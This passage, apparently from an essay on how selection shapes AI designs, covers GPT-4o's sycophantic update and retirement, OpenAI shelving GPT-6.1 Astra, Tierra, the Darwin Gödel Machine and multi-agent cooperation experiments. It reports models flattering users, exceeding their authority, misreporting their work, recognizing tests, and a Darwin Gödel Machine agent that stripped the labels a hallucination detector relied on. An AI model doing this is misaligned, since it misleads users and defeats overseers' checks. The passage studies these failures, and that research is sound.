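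This was selection by a breeder, and it favoured restraint. But it was one company's decision, made under unusual pressure soon after embarrassing security incidents. The company was also competing hard with Anthropic on professional work, and when it did release GPT-6.2 Astra, it advertised higher scores and lower costs. A developer that rejects one model for exceeding its authority could relax that standard later if the delay lost it customers.

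Competition can therefore affect a developer's plans long before it affects market shares. If 48% of agents exceeded their authority, and agents that stay in bounds had a growth gap of 3 a year over the rest, selection would need about 18 months to bring the 48% down to 1%. OpenAI reported that training a different model produced a larger change in its own test after eight weeks. Training can also push behavior in the opposite direction. If customers began to prefer agents that never settle for a good enough result, a developer could train its next model to behave that way and move its subscribers to it within days, without waiting for such agents to outgrow the bounded ones.

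## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour this quickly in April 2025, without meaning to. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and GPT-4o was its main model. On Thursday 24 April the company began replacing GPT-4o with an updated version, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had withdrawn it by the following Tuesday.

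### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI published two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) three days later. According to the second, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, rates the answers, and adjusts the weights so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. Each rating combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

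The April update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

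| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A quarter | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| A half | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training still favours candour if one change moves a quarter of the weight to user approval, but a second change of the same size makes it favour flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

### Approval before release

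The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it, based on how their ratings, preferences and usage compared with those for the old version. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it.

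OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It decided to launch the update because the users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this decision was wrong.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching the fault because it measured the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had begun to use as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on it.

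The update went through a kind of selection, although it never had to win customers from a rival. Training made the new version differ from its parent, and that change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. OpenAI then chose between the two versions, partly by user approval, and ran only copies of the one it chose. If the approval scores had been weaker, the testers' doubts might have stopped the update.

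The post-mortems describe a training process that pushed for approval, which can produce a model that flatters out of habit without aiming to be liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses a narrower definition of sycophancy, in which the model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, and a model that did so would be a maximizer. Since the post-mortems don't establish that GPT-4o had this aim, the episode is better evidence about how a design spreads than about whether maximizers outcompete other agents.

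### Five days from rollout to rollback

Ordinary competition could hardly have spread the update so fast. To go from 1% of users to 99% in two days, it would have needed a growth gap of about 1,700 a year, and to disappear in one day, a gap twice as large in the other direction. These figures reflect how quickly OpenAI could change its servers, not how much people liked the model.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, which reduced the flattery without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

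The rollback was possible because OpenAI still had the old weights. Unlike an extinct species, a model with no running copies can return unchanged as long as someone keeps its weights. Keeping them protects a bounded design against a developer's mistakes, provided the developer notices the mistakes and wants the old design back.

OpenAI withdrew the update long before anyone could learn how the market would respond to it. If people tire of flattery, the update might eventually have lost users to more candid rivals. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

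### How long demand kept GPT-4o alive

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that accounts lost the older models without notice when they received GPT-5, and that past conversations with GPT-4o then opened in the new model. Many users complained, and Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, attributes the backlash to GPT-5's colder manner. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceding that the company had underestimated how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even if GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

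Within 24 hours, OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It first restored the model for Plus subscribers, then within days returned it to every paying customer's menu, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to lost subscriptions. If that is right, the threat of losing customers was enough to change which model OpenAI copied.

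They rescued a different version of GPT-4o from the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. Their loyalty therefore doesn't show that the most sycophantic version would have survived, although many of them did value GPT-4o's warmth.

Altman said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep the model. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). One user quoted in ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* countered that usage had fallen only because GPT-5.2 was the default and GPT-4o was behind a paywall.

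The objection is reasonable. If one user in twenty pays, and the 0.1% refers to all users, 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o were choosing it. Many others may never have opened the menu. Even 2% is a small share, but OpenAI had set the terms on which the two models competed, so the figure doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done on equal terms.

Demand thus kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, and may have had a longer effect on its successors. OpenAI said feedback from people who preferred the old model had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust traits such as warmth. The new models were not full substitutes, though. Altman admitted that GPT-5.2 wrote less well because the company had concentrated on coding, reasoning and mathematics.

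GPT-5.1 did not last long either. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI automatically moved customized assistants that people had built on the retired models to the closest newer model.

GPT-4o remained available for longer through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers build on its models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives its API shutdown date as 14 January 2027. When OpenAI shuts down a model in the API, customers' fine-tuned versions of it stop working the same day. By contrast, anyone who has downloaded a derivative from Hugging Face can keep running it, whatever happens to the parent model.

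Shortly before GPT-4o's February retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to recreate the model themselves. Because they don't have its weights, they must either use the API, which OpenAI can close, or train or instruct a different model to imitate GPT-4o's manner.

Others asked OpenAI to release the model's weights. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a campaigner's proposal, published on 7 October, for OpenAI to release the finished model under a suitable licence and keep its data and training methods private. OpenAI would then no longer need to serve the model, and anyone willing to pay for the hardware could keep it running.

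VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a critic's less sympathetic view of the campaign. He thought GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it had led them to resist its retirement. On this account, the model's manner led to more copies of it by winning it defenders. Their influence was limited, since they could delay the retirement but OpenAI still made the decision.

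### A model stopped before release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before any customer could use it. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model exceeded its authority and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, didn't identify them.

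Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says includes a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from taking unsafe or unauthorized actions.

This choice is close to the one between a maximizer and a bounded agent. Customers with difficult work want an agent that keeps trying, but an agent that rarely gives up may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. In principle, an agent can be both persistent and bounded. It can keep looking after a failed search, then stop once it has booked an acceptable flight for €190. OpenAI apparently had trouble keeping the model from giving up too early without also weakening its respect for limits. It published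 too little to show how large the trade-off was.

In April 2025 OpenAI's test results were good and the only evidence against them was its testers' impressions, whereas with GPT-6.1 the tests showed the fault. After the sycophancy episode, the company had promised to treat deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user ratings were good. Its decision on GPT-6.1 fits that promise, although the security incidents of the previous summer gave it other reasons for caution.

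The model that did go on sale in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a related weakness. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI had faulted GPT-6.1 partly for how it described its work, so the company evidently tolerates some decline in this trait. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, its developer may copy a design that it would have rejected if it had seen how the model really behaves.

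### What control of copying costs

As long as a developer controls the copying, a bounded design only has to satisfy that developer. The developer can run it on every server the company owns even if users would rate a maximizer more highly, but the developer still has competitors.

Suppose two companies each have half the market. One runs only bounded agents and the other only maximizers, and the first loses 1% of its remaining customers to the second each month. The first company has 44% of the market after one year and 27% after five. If it loses 5% a month instead, it has 27% after one year and about 2% after five. All of the first company's agents are bounded the whole time, so counting only its own copies would show no selection.

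A company losing 5% a month would probably abandon its bounded design well before the five years ended. But customers might prefer restraint, especially businesses that would be liable if an agent broke into someone else's system. OpenAI has not published how many customers it lost to rivals in any of these episodes.

Shelving GPT-6.1 was also a fairly mild test of OpenAI's resolve. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a successor. If OpenAI lost 1% of its customers a month, it would lose less than 2% of them during that delay. If every later model also had to give up some persistence to stay within its limits, OpenAI would keep losing customers for as long as rivals accepted no such limits.

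## Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine: software under selection

Selection can also work on software without anyone approving each copy. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer filled with programs that copied themselves and competed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which a group of AI researchers built in 2025, coding agents rewrite their own code, and agents with higher test scores are more likely to leave descendants. Copying took very little computing power in both systems. Ray did not reward any particular behavior, so programs spread only if they were good at surviving and copying themselves, whereas the AI researchers chose the test used to select agents.

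### A memory full of self-copying programs

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer called Tierra, whose memory could hold 60,000 instructions. Each run began with one 80-instruction program that Ray had written only to copy itself. The program found the addresses of its beginning and end, subtracted one from the other to get its length, and reserved a block of memory of that size. It copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, released the copy as an independent program, and started on the next. Ray used a simulated computer partly because programs that evolved on a real one might become viruses that nobody could eradicate.

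The programs compete for processor time and memory. Tierra runs each program briefly in turn. When memory is about 80% full, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts deleting programs. Older ones generally go first, but a program that makes many errors goes sooner. The original program, which Ray called the ancestor, takes a little over 800 processor steps to copy itself, and its descendants fill the memory after about 400,000 steps. Ray's laptop could run 12 million steps an hour, so this took about two minutes. By then there were about 375 programs, most of which copied themselves only once before the reaper deleted them.

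New variants arise from random errors. Tierra flips a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 steps. It also flips one about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. In ordinary machine code, nearly any such change would break a program, so Ray designed a language whose programs break less easily. It has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by searching for a short pattern next to that code instead of giving an exact address.

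### Parasites, immune hosts and cheats

Programs in Tierra cannot overwrite each other, but they can run each other's code, which made parasites possible. One flipped bit can change the pattern that marks the ancestor's copying code into the pattern that marks its end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces a 45-instruction offspring that lacks the copying code. The offspring cannot reproduce on its own, but when it searches for copying code, it may find some in a nearby program and use that to copy itself. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps.

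A parasite doesn't harm its host directly, but it is shorter, so it copies itself faster and competes for the same space. It can't take over, because when hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from any copying code. Their failed searches count as errors, so the reaper deletes them sooner. The hosts then recover and the cycle starts again. The parasite's growth advantage therefore becomes a disadvantage as it spreads. This prevents the steady displacement of hosts that the replicator equation predicts when the advantage is constant.

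Some hosts, 79 instructions long, evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance. Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite.

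The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared in this population that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each depended on its neighbour to pass control back to the right place. Later, a 27-instruction cheat appeared that sat between two of these programs and intercepted control as it passed between them.

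Ray had not programmed or rewarded any of this. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, quotes him expressing surprise at the variety, and reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. If one such program had entered a memory full of ancestors, and all programs had equal processor time and equal chances of deletion, it and its descendants would have made up about 70% of the population after the ancestors had copied themselves twice, and nearly all of it after a third round.

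The growth gap in that example is large enough to satisfy anyone who predicts that weaker types will be eliminated, but the winner isn't a maximizer. It follows a fixed list of instructions and never compares options. A program that did compare them would need extra code, which slows copying when every program gets the same processor time. Such a program would spread only if its better choices more than made up for the delay. Tierra does select directly against programs that limit their own copying, as in Bostrom's nanobot example, but the penalty can be small. When the reaper deletes most programs after they have made one copy, a rule to stop after two would make little difference.

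Ray influenced the outcome by deciding how to share out processor time, without picking winners himself. Giving every program equal turns favoured short ones. When he gave longer programs proportionally longer turns, lengths stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another million or two. When he favoured long programs outright, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. The price of computing time could similarly influence which AI agent designs spread, even if nobody set out to choose between them.

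Long programs also copy less reliably. At Ray's error rates, a copy of the ancestor has a 3% to 8% chance of containing an error, while a copy of a 1,000-instruction program has a 33% to 63% chance. Two populations died out soon after their typical length rose above the 400s. Ray thought their programs had probably accumulated errors until none could reproduce accurately, which in the Price equation would mean that the transmission term outweighed the selection term.

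Parasites helped preserve variety among competing programs. Ray switched mutation off and started a population with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest remained. When he added a single type of parasite, 15 of the 20 remained after a slightly longer run. A plausible reason is that parasites held back the most common hosts, which helped the less common ones survive. Less efficient programs can therefore survive fast selection if more successful ones attract something that exploits them.

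### Breeding coding agents by test score

Computer scientists call a system open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces research on open-ended systems from artificial life, Tierra's field, to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

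Each of their agents consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which supplies the model's tools, its instructions and the order of its work. The model's weights never change, so only the code evolves. The first agent could run commands and edit files, but to change one line of a file it had to rewrite the whole file. The system then repeated four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
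2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score.

The researchers used two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in Python software, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

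On the full Polyglot benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of this shortfall is expected, because the agent that scores highest among many on a short test is likely to have been lucky. The first agent, which nobody had selected for its score, did about equally well on the short test and the full benchmark.

The evolved code could also remain useful after the model it evolved with was replaced. When the researchers switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same new model. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, beat the original agent by only a little over one percentage point with either Claude model.

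The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent. Copying an agent's code costs practically nothing, but testing one on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About half of the new agents could no longer edit code, so they dropped out after the first ten tasks. Even when copying is cheap, selection can be expensive if someone has to pay to find out which copies are better. Tierra needed no separate test because a program succeeded by copying itself.

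### Why keeping weaker agents helped

The system favours parents with high scores, but also parents with few children. Each agent's chance of being the next parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code.

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight in the draw |
|---|---|---|
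| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each child an agent produces reduces its chance of being chosen to produce another, which prevents one successful family from taking over. An agent that solves half the tasks and already has nine children is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth of them and has none. The reverse happens with random copying on Hugging Face, where a base model with more derivatives is more likely to gain the next one.

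Zhang and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributed by running versions without that part. The first agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on the Polyglot subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

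The version in the last row has no archive. It resembles Harris's simplest case, in which every program designs exactly one successor, so a bad change affects everything that follows. It made no progress on Polyglot.

The version that always builds on the highest scorer is a better test of the idea that fast selection should eliminate everything but the current best. It improved, but finished about ten points behind the full method on SWE-bench. One reason is that useful changes sometimes lower the score at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that always chose the leader would probably have abandoned both lines.

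Another reason to keep lower-scoring agents is that the scores are noisy. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its result on 60 tasks will typically be off by about six points. An agent that leads by five points may therefore be no better than the one behind it. If the system keeps both, it can correct a wrong ranking later.

These comparisons have limits. On Polyglot, the gap between the full method and the version that always picks the leader is four tasks out of 50. The full method averaged 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result was not due to one lucky run. The other version has only one reported score per benchmark. The full method also cost more than twice as much on SWE-bench as the versions in the last two rows.

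If the result holds, a developer that wants the best agent next year has a reason to keep some that are not the best today. Archived agents are files that are cheap to store, but running copies still compete for chips and customers, and a developer would normally sell only the best agent. A bounded agent could therefore remain in an archive indefinitely while every running copy was a maximizer. Ray's system similarly saved more than 29,000 types of self-copying program to disk. He could use them to start new populations, but saving a program did not prevent it from dying out in a run where others outcompeted it.

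### Successors in 2026

Researchers building later systems have mostly looked for better ways to decide which weaker agents are worth developing. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which first appeared in late 2025. This system rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be a good parent.

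In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), weaker agents also provide evidence. The model proposing a change can compare how agents from different families handled the same task and identify what one did right where another failed. The comparison uses existing results, so it requires no extra testing.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes another system, Dream-RSI, which improves the strategy for exploring new ideas and leaves the coding agent unchanged. It does this by trying out strategies on replays of past searches.

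*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor, by some of the same researchers, now working with Meta. In the original system, an agent could not change the procedure that proposed improvements. *Hyperagents* made that procedure part of the agent's own code. The new system matched the original's gains on Polyglot and beat it at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots. The agents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. An improvement procedure that had evolved on the reviewing and robotics tasks also helped produce better agents for grading olympiad mathematics. Versions without an archive made little or no progress, which supports the earlier result.

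In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents could not change how the system scored them or chose parents. For this reason, Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding, though others think it is becoming more like an ecosystem. *Hyperagents* also reports a preliminary experiment in which agents could try to improve how parents were chosen. An agent with unrestricted control over that choice could give its own line more descendants without solving any more tasks, and selection would then favour success at being copied for its own sake, as it does in Tierra.

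### Getting what the test rewards

The best SWE-bench agent had learned to edit files a few lines at a time, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. The second change is a step towards maximizing, although an agent that always stops after a fixed number of attempts is still bounded. The benchmark rewarded solved tasks without penalizing effort. The better agents generally cost more to run than the first agent, but some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

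A different scoring rule could favour the agent that stops earlier. Suppose one agent makes three attempts at each of 100 tasks and solves 50, while another makes one attempt at each and solves 40. If each solved task earns one point, the first agent wins by 50 to 40. If the rule also deducts 0.06 points for each attempt, the second wins by 34 to 32.

However, Zhang and colleagues found a weakness in selection by a test when they tried to use it to remove a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of using the tool. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code add hidden labels to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained those labels, it was imitating a tool's output. They told the agents not to change the labels, then ran the system for 150 rounds.

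One agent actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage, but without solving the problem. Its code no longer added the labels, so the model had none to imitate and the detector found nothing. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming happened more often when they left the code visible.

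The modified code looks rather like ordinary tidying, in which the agent replaced the labelled text with a neater format, so it is unclear whether anything in the agent was aiming at a higher score. The change would have earned a higher score either way, just as the petrol stations in Alchian's example kept lucky drivers on the road. A population of agents can therefore come to exploit its test even if none of them is trying to maximize its score.

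Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to what the test measures. A breeder who wanted restraint could do the same by counting a task as solved only if the agent stayed within its authority. An agent that solves 50% of tasks but exceeds its authority in half of those would then score 25%, while one that solves 40% and always stays within its authority would score 40%. If both have the same number of children, the formula makes the restrained agent about 3.5 times as likely to be the next parent.

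The reckless agent would stay in the archive, however, because the system keeps every agent that can edit code and gives each some chance of becoming a parent. This keeps promising agents available after a bad score, but it also keeps designs that a breeder might want to eliminate permanently. To exclude those designs, the breeder would have to admit only agents that show restraint, and test for it in a way that agents could not defeat by changing what they record.

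## Experiments in which language-model agents compete over generations

Since late 2024, several research groups have had language-model agents play games in which each agent's payoff depends on the other players, then copied the agents that did well. Payoffs in a market are similarly linked, since one seller's price changes what the others can earn. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, each agent took its coding test alone, so the others could not affect its score. Most of the game-playing agents differ in how generous or aggressive they are, which is not the same as how hard they pursue a goal.

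### Learning from the richest half

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used the donor game, a standard way to study generosity among strangers. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round they form pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. Giving nothing always leaves the donor with the most units in that round, but if everyone gave everything, the average agent would have 30,720 units after 12 rounds. No two agents meet twice, so donors can benefit from generosity only through their reputation. Each donor sees what its partner gave in the previous round, and how the recipient of that gift had behaved before.

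Each agent writes a short strategy before play begins. When the game ends, the six richest agents survive. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, write modified versions, and join the next game. This continues for ten generations. Each newcomer therefore has six parents and can deliberately try to improve on their strategies.

All 12 agents in a run used the same language model, and the outcome depended on which one. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, the agents failed to establish cooperation in two of the five runs. First-generation donors in those two runs gave 44% and 47% of their wealth on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs.

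Selection probably explains only part of this. In the best run with each model, generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations with Claude but in only two with GPT-4o. Claude newcomers also often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors had used, while GPT-4o newcomers wrote stingier ones. This difference between newcomers and survivors belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Separating the two effects would require testing the newcomers' strategies against a fixed set of opponents, which Vallinder and Hughes left for later work.

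Changing the payoff made less difference than changing the model. The pattern was the same when recipients got 1.5 or 3 times the donation. When donors could also pay to reduce a partner's wealth, Claude's agents became richer, while Gemini's agents punished their partners in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

Each agent was prompted to maximize its units and told that the best half would survive. The experiment could therefore test only which strategies agents settle on when given that goal. The generous agents that prospered in the Claude runs had the same goal as the stingy ones in the GPT-4o runs.

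### Aggression in repeated dilemmas

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the agents' dispositions directly in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into computer programs. In each round, each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, so a player has plenty of time to punish a defector.

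Each population has 12 players, and everyone plays everyone else. The simulation then picks one player to clone, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the clone replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until only one attitude is left, which took 29 steps in one example.

An attitude with no advantage should take over about as often as its starting share. From an equal start, that would be a third of the time, but aggression took over in only 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Aggression did better when it started with a majority. The average payoffs for ChatGPT-4o's strategies under the simplest prompt imply these earnings per round:

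| Aggressive, cooperative and neutral players at the start | Aggressive player earns | Cooperative player earns | Runs that aggression won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 4 | 2.08 | 2.47 | 14% |
| 8, 2 and 2 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 66% |

Cooperative players earn 3.00 a round with each other but only 1.55 against an aggressive player, so they need enough other cooperative players to do well. When eight of the twelve players are aggressive, the two types earn the same, and aggressive players win about two-thirds of the time, matching their share of the group.

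In most cases, aggressive strategies took over more often when the simulation had a 10% chance of reversing each move, perhaps because deliberate attacks then looked the same as accidental ones.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In runs that began with an equal mix and had no mistakes, aggression took over 2% to 27% of the time, still less than a third. Cooperation was the most common winner in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Mistakes made aggression more likely to win in all 12.

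The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the game. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 that began with eight aggressive players, aggressive strategies won 12% of the time under the simplest prompt and 59% when the model first criticized and rewrote its strategies. But the rewriting also narrowed the gap in cooperation rates between aggressive and cooperative strategies from 56 percentage points to 16, so the surviving strategies labeled "aggressive" were often fairly cooperative.

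### Larger groups favour selfish agents

A cooperative player can punish a defector directly in a two-player match, but in a large anonymous group its only way to do so is to stop cooperating with everyone. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user gave the assistant one of two attitudes, Selfish or Collective.

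In every generation, each assistant plays at least four games of 20 rounds in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares payoffs with another user chosen at random and is more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations on each of three games. In the public goods game, players pay into a fund that benefits everyone equally. In the disaster game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a loss. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows. Welfare in the table is the players' total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result to the best.

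| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some groups of four consist entirely of Collective users, who earn well and attract imitators. The payoff formula probably matters too. The public fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. If the multiplier had grown with the group, from 2 to 32, the player would have got back 0.5 in both.

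Both 2026 studies included GPT-5.4 Mini, but their results were very different. Its aggressive strategies took over in 2% of Zúñiga Bolívar's runs that had an equal start and the simplest prompt. In the other study's groups of 64, its Selfish strategies ended up with 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the disaster game. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying rule or population size explains such differences, and the games also differ.

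### Who gets compared with whom

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that population size can reverse the outcome even if the game stays the same. They tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in another version of the disaster game. Six players hold 40 units each and pay into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a disaster may wipe out everyone's savings.

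The researchers measured what each model earned in mixed groups and calculated which model would be most common in the long run if players tended to copy others who earned more. The experiment therefore has no set number of generations. In a population of six, a single group, selection favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share of 20, provided the risk of disaster was moderate or high.

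For example, if five players pay 20 and one pays 18, the pool reaches 118, short of the target, and the chance of disaster is 90%. On average, the player who paid less keeps 2.2 units and the others keep 2.0. That player does best in the group, but any player in a group that reached the target keeps about 20. A population of six has only one group, so there is no such player to copy. Schaffer's firms gain in the same way when they hurt a rival more than themselves. Huynh and colleagues also mention an experiment in which prompts became uncooperative when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

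None of the five models behaved like a consistent maximizer. Four contributed even when there was no risk of disaster and contributing could only lose them money. Several could identify which choice had the higher average payoff, but their contributions hardly changed. In a separate condition, the prompt included a statement that only the player's own final cash mattered, and most models then contributed less at zero risk. This came close to comparing the same model with and without an instruction to maximize. But the researchers left the payoffs from that condition out of their selection calculation, so the two versions never competed for copies.

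### Paying for accuracy or charging for words

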